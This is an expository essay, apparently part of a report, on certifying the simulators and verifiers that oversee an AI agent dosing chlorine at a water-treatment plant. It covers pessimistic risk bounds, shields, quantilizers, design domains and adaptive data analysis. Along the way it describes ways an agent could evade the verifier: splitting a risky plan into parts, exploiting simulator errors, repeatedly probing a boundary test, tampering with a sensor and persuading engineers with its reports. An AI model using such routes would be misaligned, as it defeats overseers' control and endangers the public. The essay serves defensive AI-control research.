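Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies the simplest setting, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among several actions. It proves limits on how far the learner's results fall short, but these hold only on average, not with high probability, and the learner may make mistakes along the way. A verifier that has to be right the first time would need a stronger guarantee.

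*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a type of model that predicts the result of only one recommended action in each situation and allows any result for the others. The plant's engineers could reasonably use such a model to represent ignorance. If an action could have any result, its worst case is certain harm, so the verifier blocks it.

### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

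In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy from existing records without trying anything new. It is prone to the optimizer's curse and often favours actions that appear only once or twice in the records. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyses a remedy that subtracts a penalty Γ from each action's estimated value.

The penalty must be at least as large as the estimation error for every situation, action and step at once, with high probability. If it is, the learned policy's expected total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

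2 · Σ E[Γ(s, a)]

where the sum runs over the steps and the average is over what the *best* policy would do. The records therefore don't have to cover bad actions well. Poor coverage is costly only if the best policy needs unfamiliar actions.

A verifier would add the penalty to the estimated risk instead. In the earlier example, 1,000 plans each have a 3 percent risk, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With a penalty of four standard deviations, or 2 points, the verifier has only about a 3 percent chance of underestimating the risk of even one plan, no matter how the agent searches among them.

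However, the penalty equals the entire 2 percent risk that the specification allows, so the verifier would block even a completely safe plan about half the time. If better data cut the errors to a fifth of their current size, the penalty would fall to 0.4 points and the verifier could approve plans with an estimated risk of up to 1.6 percent.

The engineers also have to know how large the errors can be. Jin, Yang and Wang prove that a certain penalty is large enough to cover them if the probabilities of what comes next depend linearly on a known list of features. The penalty is largest for actions whose features rarely appear in the records, so it would correctly be large for an unusual combination of dose and temperature. But if a new chemical isn't among the features, a plan that uses it gets the same penalty as an otherwise identical plan that doesn't.

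### Taking the most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to whole theories of the world. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could overrule the member who correctly predicts harm. The committee can't underestimate the risk if it adopts the highest estimate any member gives, because one of those estimates comes from the right theory.

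The method first discards the least plausible theories. It ranks all the theories by their posterior probability, which is how probable each one is given the data. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then estimates an action's risk as the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts.

The main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true risk, at any time and for any action, provided that

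α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

The proof relies on the data coming from the true theory, which makes them unlikely to count heavily against it. The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never does, the method always keeps the true theory. The guarantee covers every action at once, so an agent can't defeat it by searching for an action with a low estimate.

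The verifier's decision can depend on α, as the two simulators that fit the same plant records show. Suppose the engineers assign 95 percent probability to the simulator in which only dirt matters, which predicts breaches 6 percent of the time under a constant high dose. They assign 5 percent to the one in which only the dose matters, which predicts breaches 10 percent of the time. With an 8 percent limit on breaches, the verifier approves the plan if α is 0.1, because the method discards the second simulator, but blocks it if α is 0.01, because the method keeps both. More records of the same kind will never change the probabilities assigned to the simulators.

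With many theories, α has to be tiny. If the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand and the engineers accept a 5 percent chance of failure, α must be below 0.00005. At that level, the method may keep some very unlikely theories that predict disaster. (If the data are independent samples from one fixed source, a simpler rule eventually works without choosing α, but the theorem doesn't say how many samples it needs.)

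The true theory must also be on the list. In the paper's example, the true chance of an event is 50 percent, but the only theories with any prior probability put it at, say, 40 and 60 percent. As data come in, the posterior swings between the two, and each comes arbitrarily close to certainty infinitely often. If the event is harmful, the method will therefore sometimes discard the 60 percent theory and report a risk of 40 percent, which is too low.

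Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm, for instance by interfering with a chlorine sensor. Until the agent first tampers, "harm occurred" and "the sensor recorded harm" fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the method very probably keeps both theories. If the "harm occurred" theory counts tampering as harm, the verifier could block the first attempt.

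### What the experiment found

The researchers tested the method on an artificial game with ten actions. Each action's average reward depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which gave 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode, so the most rewarding actions were also dangerous. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each version of the safety check.

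With a small α, the method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. With values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than a simpler check that averages the predicted risk over all theories. The cautious method therefore had no clear advantage over the average in this game, although only the cautious method comes with the theorem.

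More worryingly, when α was large, the method usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. It still overestimated risk in most cases, because it was cautious about actions that weren't very dangerous. A verifier can therefore look cautious overall while failing on the plans that matter most. The method also had an advantage in this experiment, because the true theory was always on the list.

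### From theories to a trained predictor

The 2024 paper leaves several problems open. Computing the posterior over a realistic number of theories is hard, as is finding the most cautious theory quickly enough to check each action. A neural network that estimates the risk will make errors, and an agent might learn to exploit them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes up part of this agenda. It proposes training a network to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, including statements about harm. A safety check then compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. The check uses the network's own estimates with a cautious threshold and doesn't search for the most pessimistic plausible theory.

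Their main theorem is about whether training might produce a predictor that lets harm through:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that both should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards such errors. But it acknowledges that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

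This addresses the worry that a predictor might acquire goals of its own. It helps less with the simulator that omits a length of pipe, because the paper excludes honest mistakes from lack of data and measures safety against the posterior rather than reality. It explicitly leaves open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

### What caution costs over a long plan

Small amounts of caution add up. Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of harm is at most 0.2 percent at each step, whatever has happened before. Over 500 steps, the bound on the total risk is

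1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

If the true chance is 0.01 percent at each step and the steps are independent, the real risk is about 5 percent. A verifier that uses the pessimistic model and a limit of 10 percent would still block the plan.

To approve it, the engineers would have to lower the bound to about 0.021 percent per step. If they rely on random tests, they need about 1,500 tests without any harm to support the original bound with 95 percent confidence, and about 14,200 to support the lower one.

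The agent could get around the limit by submitting the plan in ten parts. Each part has 50 steps and a bound of 9.5 percent, so the verifier would approve all ten, but the bound on the whole plan would still be 63 percent. Bengio and colleagues (2026) warn that many individually acceptable outputs can add up to a larger risk. They suggest giving the system a total risk budget and deducting from it with each output.

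The bound is so high partly because it assumes the worst at every step. If the engineers give the higher rate a probability of only 1 in 20 and otherwise expect the lower rate, the average risk over 500 steps is about 8 percent, and the plan passes. Suilen and colleagues describe related methods, such as requiring a plan to be safe in cases that together have a 99 percent probability, rather than in every possible case. These methods block fewer safe plans, but the engineers also need evidence for the 1 in 20 probability.

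Blocking a plan isn't always the safe choice either. If the river suddenly turns dirty, the old dose may be too weak, and a verifier that blocks every change of dose would keep it in place. Bengio and colleagues (2026) assume a setting in which withholding an answer is the conservative option, and say that other settings need a separate analysis. Water keeps flowing through the plant even when the verifier blocks a change, so the engineers also need a bound on the risk of changing nothing.

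### Who certifies the envelope?

A sceptic will object that this argument assumes what the engineers had to show. The proof relies at every step on the true behaviour, P*, lying within the envelope. That is itself a claim that the model is adequate, and for an open-ended agent it has to hold for every reachable action. If P* is outside the envelope for one situation and action, a plan that includes them may be riskier than the model's worst case, and an agent that searches for plans with low predicted risk may well find it.

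Widening the ranges doesn't always help. All the models in a robust decision process share the same list of situations and actions, so wider ranges can't add a situation that nobody listed, such as a corroded pipe. The standard methods also commonly assume that the models agree on which transitions are impossible, so if the modellers wrongly gave an event a probability of zero, its probability stays at zero in every case the verifier considers.

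The best reply is that containment requires much less than accuracy. In the bypass example, the engineers didn't need to know that the water turns cloudy 5 percent of the time, only that it does so 2 to 10 percent of the time. More importantly, they can sometimes justify a bound without testing, or even imagining, the plans it covers.

Conservation of mass is one example. Suppose a tank holds a million litres of water with 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, or 1 kilogram in all, and the plant has another 2 kilograms in store. As long as the tank stays full and no more chlorine arrives, the average concentration in the tank can't exceed 3 milligrams per litre. This is true for every route, pump schedule and control program, including those the agent hasn't thought of yet. The objection is right that containment has to cover every reachable action, but this example shows that it's possible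 to have evidence for such a broad claim.

But the bound depends on conditions that the agent may be able to change. It could order more chlorine. It could also drain half the tank before adding the stored chlorine, which would raise the average to 5 milligrams per litre. Even if the tank stays full, the law limits only the average, so the concentration at the outlet could be higher if the water is badly mixed. The law also doesn't protect against too *little* chlorine, because chlorine reacts with other substances and stops killing germs.

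Other harms have no comparable limit. You can't tell from conservation of mass whether a new chemical is poisonous, for example. No physical law usefully limits how operators will respond to an alarm after months of trusting the agent, or what a rewritten control program will do.

For these harms the engineers have to rely on tests, expert judgement or a list of theories, and the objection applies in full. Each of those sources is weakest for actions unlike any that people have tried. To be sure that the model includes what would actually happen after such an action, the engineers have to allow any outcome, and the verifier will then block the plan. In practice, this restricts the agent to actions whose effects somebody has bounded.

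## Can the agent be confined to questions the model can answer?

The engineers at the water-treatment plant could restrict the agent from the start, rather than wait for a conservative envelope to rule out most of its ideas. They would certify the simulator for a query class they have evidence about, such as the usual doses on the normal route, and let the agent do only what falls inside it. The verifier would reject the bypass without running the simulator, so the simulator's errors about the bypass would no longer matter.

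If people fix the purpose first, the agent can't change it. But the engineers then have to keep the agent inside the query class, and they need a safe fallback in case the plant leaves it anyway.

### Where a driverless car may drive

Makers of automated vehicles already work in this order. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines a driving feature's *operational design domain* as, in effect, the conditions its makers designed it for. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation relies on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

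A draft of the UN's global technical regulation for autonomous vehicles requires manufacturers to define the domain in detail. They must describe where the vehicle operates, the types and condition of the roads, speed limits, weather, light and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Snow can put a car outside its written domain within a minute, so the system also has to notice the exit and respond safely, for instance by pulling over. Recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have the vehicle's data recorder log each exit and the fallback response. A car usually leaves its domain because conditions change around it, but the plant's agent could also choose to leave because the bypass is cheaper.

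### A simple controller in reserve

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a system called Simplex. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, explains that it combines two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. The University of Illinois slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* show a complex controller that performs well, a simple and highly reliable one, and a safety check that switches to the simple one when necessary.

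Sorting is an easy case because a company can check the result without a world model or any understanding of the program that produced it. The company can use a fast sorting program that nobody has proved correct, check whether each result is a correctly sorted version of the list, and run a slow, proven program if it isn't.

At the plant, the simple controller might be the fixed dosing rule that operators used before they had the agent. The check has to switch to that rule while it can still prevent harm. If water takes two hours to flow from the dosing point to the outlet, by the time a sensor at the outlet detects a bad dose, two hours' worth of badly dosed water is already on its way. The check therefore needs some model of what happens next.

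### Looking far enough ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate when to intervene in a learning agent's choices. A *shield* either gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step or replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one.

In one of their examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The agent tries to save energy, but nobody knows how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

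At 95 litres the tank isn't yet overflowing, but if the agent opens the valve, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres may flow in and none out. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres, enough to last three seconds with the valve closed.

A program finds these limits by treating the problem as a game between the agent and the tank. It starts with a list of all the safe situations. It then removes every situation in which no action is sure to lead to another one on the list. This may leave other situations without a way out, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. The final list W satisfies:

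W = {safe situations s : some action a leads only to situations in W, whatever the tank does within the model}

The shield permits an action only if every result that the model allows is in W.

This model says nothing about the heater, the part nobody understands. The guarantee also covers every policy the agent could possibly build out of opening and closing the valve. The agent's plans can therefore be open-ended as long as its actions aren't. Exact risks for every plan could have required a globally correct model, but the shield needs only ranges for the flows, because its specification simply forbids certain events. (A specification that allows a small probability of harm needs a different kind of shield, the subject of *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).)

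The guarantee is still conditional, because Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that the rules hold as long as the tank behaves in ways the model allows. If a cracked pipe lets in another litre per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the floor.

### A quadrotor that started by falling

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested a similar safeguard on real flying robots. Their model treats a quadrotor as a single point with a height and a vertical speed. A *disturbance* stands for everything the model leaves out, and they assume only that it stays within certain bounds. They use *reachability analysis* to calculate the safe set, which is all the combinations of height and speed from which a safety controller can avoid the floor under any disturbance within those bounds.

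For example, suppose full thrust slows a fall by 5 metres per second squared, and the disturbance can take away 1.5 of that. A quadrotor falling at speed v then needs a height of

v² / (2 × 3.5)

to stop in time, or about 0.57 metres at 2 metres per second. Above that height the learning algorithm may do as it likes. At the limit, the safety controller takes over.

In the first experiment, the researchers set all the learning algorithm's parameters to zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall. The safety controller applied full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the floor. After about a minute, the quadrotor was roughly following a path between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres, and it never crashed. The algorithm could not fly the quadrotor at the start, so the safety did not come from the algorithm's competence.

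In another experiment, the researchers assumed a disturbance of up to 2 metres per second squared, which was ample for normal flight. After about 45 seconds they turned on a fan, and the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, even though the safety controller was running. It stayed off the ground when they added a monitor that compared the disturbance with the assumed bounds. The safe set was therefore reliable only when those bounds were accurate.

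Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations scale poorly with the number of quantities, although methods that split a system into loosely connected parts can help. Their quadrotor model had two quantities, and a water-treatment plant has many more.

### Staying close to what operators do

Another kind of restriction relies on people's past behaviour instead of a model of the plant. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed *quantilizers* as an alternative to agents that always pick the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution D, such as how often experienced operators would take each action in the current situation. It ranks these actions by score, which might be the electricity saved, and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative frequencies with which the operators would choose them.

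The actions in the top fraction had a total probability of q under D, and the quantilizer scales this up to 1. Every other action gets a probability of zero. No action a therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Let h(a) be the probability that action a causes harm. Then:

risk with the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·h(a) = (operators' risk) / q

If the operators' choices cause harm once in 100,000 times and q is 1 percent, the quantilizer causes harm at most once in 1,000. It reaches this limit if every harmful action ranks in the top 1 percent, as might happen if the score came from a simulator that the agent had learned to exploit. The bound covers this worst case, so it holds however wrong the simulator is. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also shows that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

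The engineers do have to know the operators' risk. To be 95 percent confident that it is below one in 100,000, they need about 300,000 decisions without harm. If operators make one decision an hour, that takes 34 years.

Quantilizers also need the distribution of the operators' actions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model. The bound then depends on the risk of the model's imitation of the operators. If the imitation occasionally uses a chemical that no operator would use, the quantilizer may use it up to 1/q times as often as the imitation does.

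Carey (2019) tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading scores in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was scored on leaning forward. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. With q at 1 percent, a quantilizer working from 3,835 human demonstrations did substantially better than plain imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation but still beat the maximising agent.

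The bound covers only harms, and Carey shows that the case for quantilizing weakens if actions can also have large benefits that the score omits. For example, operators who adjust the dose by hand may spot leaks on the way. A quantilizer that favours remote adjustments would lose that benefit without scoring any lower.

### What happens over many steps

The bound applies to a single choice. If a quantilizer chooses separately at each of H steps, a sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)ᴴ times as likely as it was under the operators.

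Suppose that the water becomes unsafe only if someone takes three unusual actions in a row, and that operators take each action independently 1 percent of the time. If all three score well, a quantilizer that works step by step will take them all.

| Who chooses | Chance of the harmful sequence |
|---|---|
| Operators | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Quantilizer choosing among whole plans, q = 1% | At most 1 in 10,000 |
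| Quantilizer choosing at each step, q = 1% | Up to 100% |

The engineers should therefore have the quantilizer choose among whole plans if they can. They can approximate this simply by drawing 100 complete plans from the trusted distribution and using the one with the best score. A harmful plan can be chosen only if it is among the 100, so the risk is at most 100 times the operators' risk. But this requires a trusted source of whole plans, and the engineers have far fewer examples of month-long plans than of single doses.

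Choosing step by step is less dangerous if harms don't build on each other. If the operators' choices carry a risk of at most one in 100,000 at each step, *whatever has happened before*, each quantilized step adds at most one in 1,000. Fifty steps then add at most 5 percent. To bring the total down to one in 1,000, q would have to be 50 percent, so the agent would avoid only the worse half of what operators do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalises quantilizing in repeated games under a similar independence assumption and gives an efficient way to find the policy. The assumption seems doubtful at the plant, where today's dose affects tomorrow's water.

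### Who checks the boundary?

All the methods except quantilizing need a test for whether the agent is still inside the domain, and that test can be wrong too. For example, in a further experiment with the quadrotor, Fisac and colleagues let the system revise its own disturbance bounds. After ten seconds of data, it calculated a safe set that was too large.

These errors, like errors in the simulator, matter more when an agent keeps submitting plans. If the test has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each forbidden plan, an agent that submits 100 of them has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

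The best reply is that the test's task is easier than the simulator's. Finding out whether a valve is open is easier than predicting tomorrow's water, and engineers can test a sensor for a two-position valve very thoroughly. Often they can avoid needing a test by locking the bypass and giving the agent a dosing pump that can't deliver more than 3 milligrams per litre at the plant's normal flow.

This works well for equipment that the engineers control, but less well for conditions that nobody sets, such as a new kind of organic matter in the river or operators who have stopped watching the gauges. A lock can't keep those conditions inside the domain, and the engineers may not have a sensor for them.

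### Effects that cross the boundary

An action inside the domain can have effects outside it. A permitted dose may slowly corrode lead pipes in the town. The agent's reports to its supervisors are also actions, and a persuasive one could lead an engineer to open the bypass herself. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had acted beyond the intended boundaries of tests. Anthropic made its disclosure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*.

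Engineers can limit what crosses the boundary so that they don't have to model everything beyond it. Suppose the water leaving the plant stays within the ranges of chlorine, alkalinity and flow that the town has had for ten years, in the same combinations, and remains at the extremes no longer than it has in that time. The pipes will then carry much the same water as before, so the ten years of experience are evidence about the effects of the agent's actions too. Similarly, the engineers can cut the agent's network access instead of predicting what it would do online.

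This reply depends on measuring the right things. If the agent's dosing changes a by-product that nobody measures, the water can differ from any the pipes have carried before while every recorded quantity looks normal. The agent's written reports are even harder to limit than its dosing, because there is no safe range for words. The engineers could have the agent fill in a fixed form, but they would learn less from the form than from a report.

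### What the agent can no longer do

A narrow domain also removes much of the reason to use a capable agent. If the agent may only adjust the dose between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre, a much simpler controller might do nearly as well.

Alshiekh and colleagues found that their shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and usually learned faster. But crashing a simulated car also lowers the agent's score, so the agent lost little when the shield prevented crashes. The bypass, by contrast, does save electricity and may be safe, so blocking it could forgo a real gain. Quantilizers have a similar limitation. *When to use quantilization* observes that they improve on imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than average, so they can't help when the best idea is one that no operator has had.

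An agent confined to a narrow domain can still be very useful. A driverless taxi that never leaves one city is useful to the people who live there. The domain can also grow. After 20 seconds of flight data, Fisac's quadrotor calculated a new safe set that was larger than its cautious first one but smaller than its mistaken second one. It could then resume flying close to the floor.

The plant's agent could help with this by proposing extensions without carrying them out. If it suggested the bypass, the engineers could run water through it into a holding tank, measure the chlorine, correct the simulator and add the bypass to the query class. The agent could still come up with new options, but people would decide what to certify.

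That takes staff and time for every extension, and extensions can interact. If the engineers approve ten optional changes to the plant after testing each by itself, the agent can combine them in 1,024 ways. The tests cover only 11 of these, including the plant with no changes. Unless the engineers have reason to think the changes don't interact, they should let the agent use only one at a time.

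## Can validation keep up with new questions?

The engineers at the water-treatment plant could make testing part of normal operation instead of approving extensions to the query class one at a time. They would compare the simulator's predictions with the results of each plan, correct the simulator, and keep revising the list of queries it may answer. This suits an open-ended agent better than a one-time credibility assessment, as long as evidence about a new question arrives before the answer matters.

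### A simulation that changes with the plant

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular system, such as a single aircraft engine, that engineers keep updating with data from that system and use to make decisions about it. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) concludes that a twin has to be validated continually, in response to changes in the physical system, the models, the data and the task for which people use the predictions. The plant's agent can change both the physical system and the task in an afternoon, by rerouting the water and then asking about the new route.

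The National Academies committee lists continual validation and validation outside the tested conditions among the areas that need research, and says nobody has established how much of this validation can run automatically while a digital twin is in use. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of the same report, warns that a system may drift into states far from those the engineers first checked. After a major change, they may have to redefine and rebuild much of the twin. The chapter acknowledges that thorough validation will almost certainly slow progress.

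Continual validation also creates a statistical problem. Engineers who test a simulator once can use all their data for that test, but if they test it every week, they must either collect new data each time or reuse old data. Reuse is risky when earlier results influence the next question.

### When answers shape the next question

Suppose the engineers have independent records of 10,000 hours at the plant. Each question asks how often something happens, such as how often chlorine decays faster than the simulator predicts. If the engineers write down k questions before looking at the n records, they can be 95 percent confident that every observed rate is within

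√(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n)

of the true one. For a million questions, this margin is only about 3 percentage points.

The formula fails if later questions depend on earlier answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) began the systematic study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They point to Kaggle's data competitions, where contestants submit one model after another and see each one's score on the same test set. When Kaggle scores the final entries on unused data, the results often show that contestants had fitted their models to the quirks of that test set.

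This can happen without any attempt to cheat. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) describes an analyst who wants to predict a yes-or-no outcome from many yes-or-no features, all of which are random. She asks how often each feature agrees with the outcome in her data and keeps those that agree more than half the time. She then asks how often a majority vote of those features is right, which is her only question that depends on earlier answers. If she has as many features as records, the vote will appear to be right 67 percent of the time, but on new data it will be right half the time.

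An agent that revises its plan after each verdict can mislead the verifier in the same way, in addition to the optimizer's curse. The simplest defence is to answer each question from unused records. Dividing the records among 1,000 questions leaves ten for each, and the margin that covers all the answers grows to about 73 percentage points. A plan with an observed risk of 2 percent could then have a true risk of 75 percent, which makes the guarantee useless.

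### Answers with noise

Dwork and colleagues found that it is better to use all the records every time and add a small random error to each answer. This error provides *differential privacy*, meaning that changing any one record barely changes the probability of any set of answers. The agent then can't learn much about which hours are in the records, so it can't easily come up with a question on which those hours are misleading.

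*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment to prove that answers that fit the records and are differentially private are also close to the truth. After the last answer, the records are replaced with another set, drawn at random according to how probable each set is given the answers. The answers must fit the new set about as well as the old one, so they must be close to the average result over all such sets, and differential privacy keeps that average close to the truth.

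With fresh shares, the number of records needed grows in proportion to the number of questions, but with noise it grows only with the square root. That is a big improvement in the long run and a modest one for small data sets. The right-hand column below comes from applying Jung's bound:

| Records | Adaptive questions | Margin with fresh shares | Margin with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 73 points | 53 points |
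| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 7 points | 5 points |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 28 points | 6 points |

Noise would therefore do little for a plant with 10,000 records.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive questions from n records. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers this limit to about n², which is roughly what adding noise achieves. Both results rely on a standard cryptographic assumption and on records with many attributes. In the proofs, an adversary uses the answers to work out which records are in the data, then asks a question on which those records are unrepresentative.

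Two later results are less encouraging for a real verifier:

- Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, proved that a method without any randomness can fail after only about n log n questions, although the adversary may need unlimited computing power.
- Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, studied records that are correlated, as successive hours at a plant usually are. In the standard framework for such data, known methods support only about n questions, and the paper proves that this can't be improved under some natural conditions.

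These are worst cases, and ordinary reuse often goes better. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers reused machine-learning benchmarks for years with less overfitting than the theory allows. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that takes advantage of this. It makes an optimistic guess at each answer and its margin, then checks the guess against held-out records. Failed checks reveal more about those records, so they widen the margins of later answers.

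The plant's agent may not be an ordinary case, though, because it may be selecting for plans that pass. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) also finds that reusing a test set can work well with a single score but fail with many criteria. The test set size needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, and a safety specification may have dozens.

### Telling the agent less

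The engineers can gain more by limiting when the agent sees answers. Suppose it has to submit its 1,000 questions in ten rounds, each a batch of 100, and sees no answers until a batch is complete. The engineers can then use 1,000 fresh records for each batch, which cuts the margin from 73 points to about 7. Questions within a batch can share the same records because they can't depend on each other's answers. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) develops a way to calculate the maximum number of rounds from a program's code before anyone runs it. For an agent that decides what to ask as it goes along, the engineers would have to impose the limit themselves.

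They could also tell the agent only whether a plan passed, not its estimated risk. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes this for AI agents that repeatedly test changes to themselves on the same benchmark. The method divides the permitted chance of error among all possible sequences of decisions.

A rough calculation shows why this helps. Each history of verdicts leads the agent to one next question, so 1,000 verdicts of "approve" or "block" allow about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible questions. The earlier formula still works if k is the number of *possible* questions, and the margin depends on k only through its logarithm. With 10,000 records, the margin is about 19 points, compared with 53 for noisy answers. If the engineers also stop after the tenth approval, most of those histories can't occur, and the margin falls to about 5 points. If an outcome never occurs in the records, they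 can then put its true rate below 0.6 percent.

This lets a fairly strict verifier work with a modest amount of data. But the agent learns only that a plan failed, not why, and after ten approvals it must wait for new records. At one record an hour, collecting 1,000 takes about six weeks. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) describes a similar delay for anyone who answers each question from newly arrived data.

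All of these methods protect only answers about the conditions the records came from, so they don't help with an unused bypass or a new chemical.

### When the agent's choices shift the data

A less extreme problem is that the agent takes familiar actions in new proportions. *Conformal prediction* is a way to put a margin around each prediction without assuming much about the model that made it. Suppose the engineers have 99 past predictions and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th error. This holds even if the simulator is bad, although the margin will then be wide.

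The argument fails when an agent chooses the next case. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) extends the method to settings where a model trained on earlier data influences which cases come next, as when researchers use it to design new proteins. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the method further, to an AI agent that makes a series of choices, each possibly based on everything observed so far.

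The repair is to give more weight to past cases that resemble what the agent now does. Suppose that in 90 of 100 past plans the water took the usual route, and the simulator's chlorine predictions were off by at most 0.1 milligrams per litre. In the other ten it took the bypass, and the errors were spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5. A margin of 0.1 covers the error in 90 percent of these plans. If the agent starts using the bypass for half its plans, the same margin covers the error only half the time. Each bypass case should now count five times as much as before, and the margin has to grow to at least 0.42 to cover the error 90 percent of the time. Half of the evidence for this new margin would come from ten plans. For a plan with an untried chemical, no past case would count, and the margin would be unlimited.

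To calculate the weights, the engineers need to know how likely the agent was to choose each case. They also need to know how its choices would have changed if the data had been different, because the agent may have learned from the same errors that were used to set the margin. They can work this out for an agent that picks among a few doses by a known rule. It is much harder for an agent that writes its own plans, because they would have to work out how likely it would have been to write the same plan if it had seen different data.

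Both papers also assume that the same action in the same circumstances keeps producing the same range of outcomes. This assumption fails if operators stop watching the gauges, unless the records include how closely they were watching.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is an average over plans. Suppose the agent submits 100 plans, the margins are right for 95 of them, and the verifier approves ten. All five plans with wrong margins could be among those ten, because a plan is more likely to pass if the simulator badly underestimates its risk. A 95 percent guarantee over all submitted plans can therefore leave half of the approved plans with wrong margins.

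### Checking that the plant still fits the model

The methods so far estimate how wrong the simulator is likely to be. Another approach is to prove that a plan is safe under a model, then keep checking that the plant stays within the behavior the model allows. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer's method for deriving such checks.

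ModelPlex turns a verified model into small programs called monitors. One kind checks whether the model permits a decision by an unverified controller, which could be an AI agent, before the decision takes effect. If the model does not permit the decision, a safe fallback takes over, as in the Simplex system. Another kind checks whether any behaviour the model allows could lead from one measurement to the next. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that the monitors are derived automatically, with a proof that they preserve the model's safety guarantee. This removes one source of human error, because nobody has to decide by hand which deviations matter.

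The hot-water tank from the work on shields makes a good example. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second and at most 1 flows out, so in the model the level can rise by at most 2 litres in a second and can't fall. The corresponding monitor is a simple inequality:

0 ≤ new level − old level ≤ 2

In the earlier case of a cracked pipe that lets in an extra litre per second, the level may rise from 93 to 96 litres in one second. The model has no behaviour that produces a 3-litre rise, so the monitor raises an alarm while the 100-litre tank still has room for 4 more. If the fallback then closes the valve at once, it breaks the rule that protects the valve from wear, but the crack alone needs at least four seconds to fill the tank, and somebody has to use that time to drain it.

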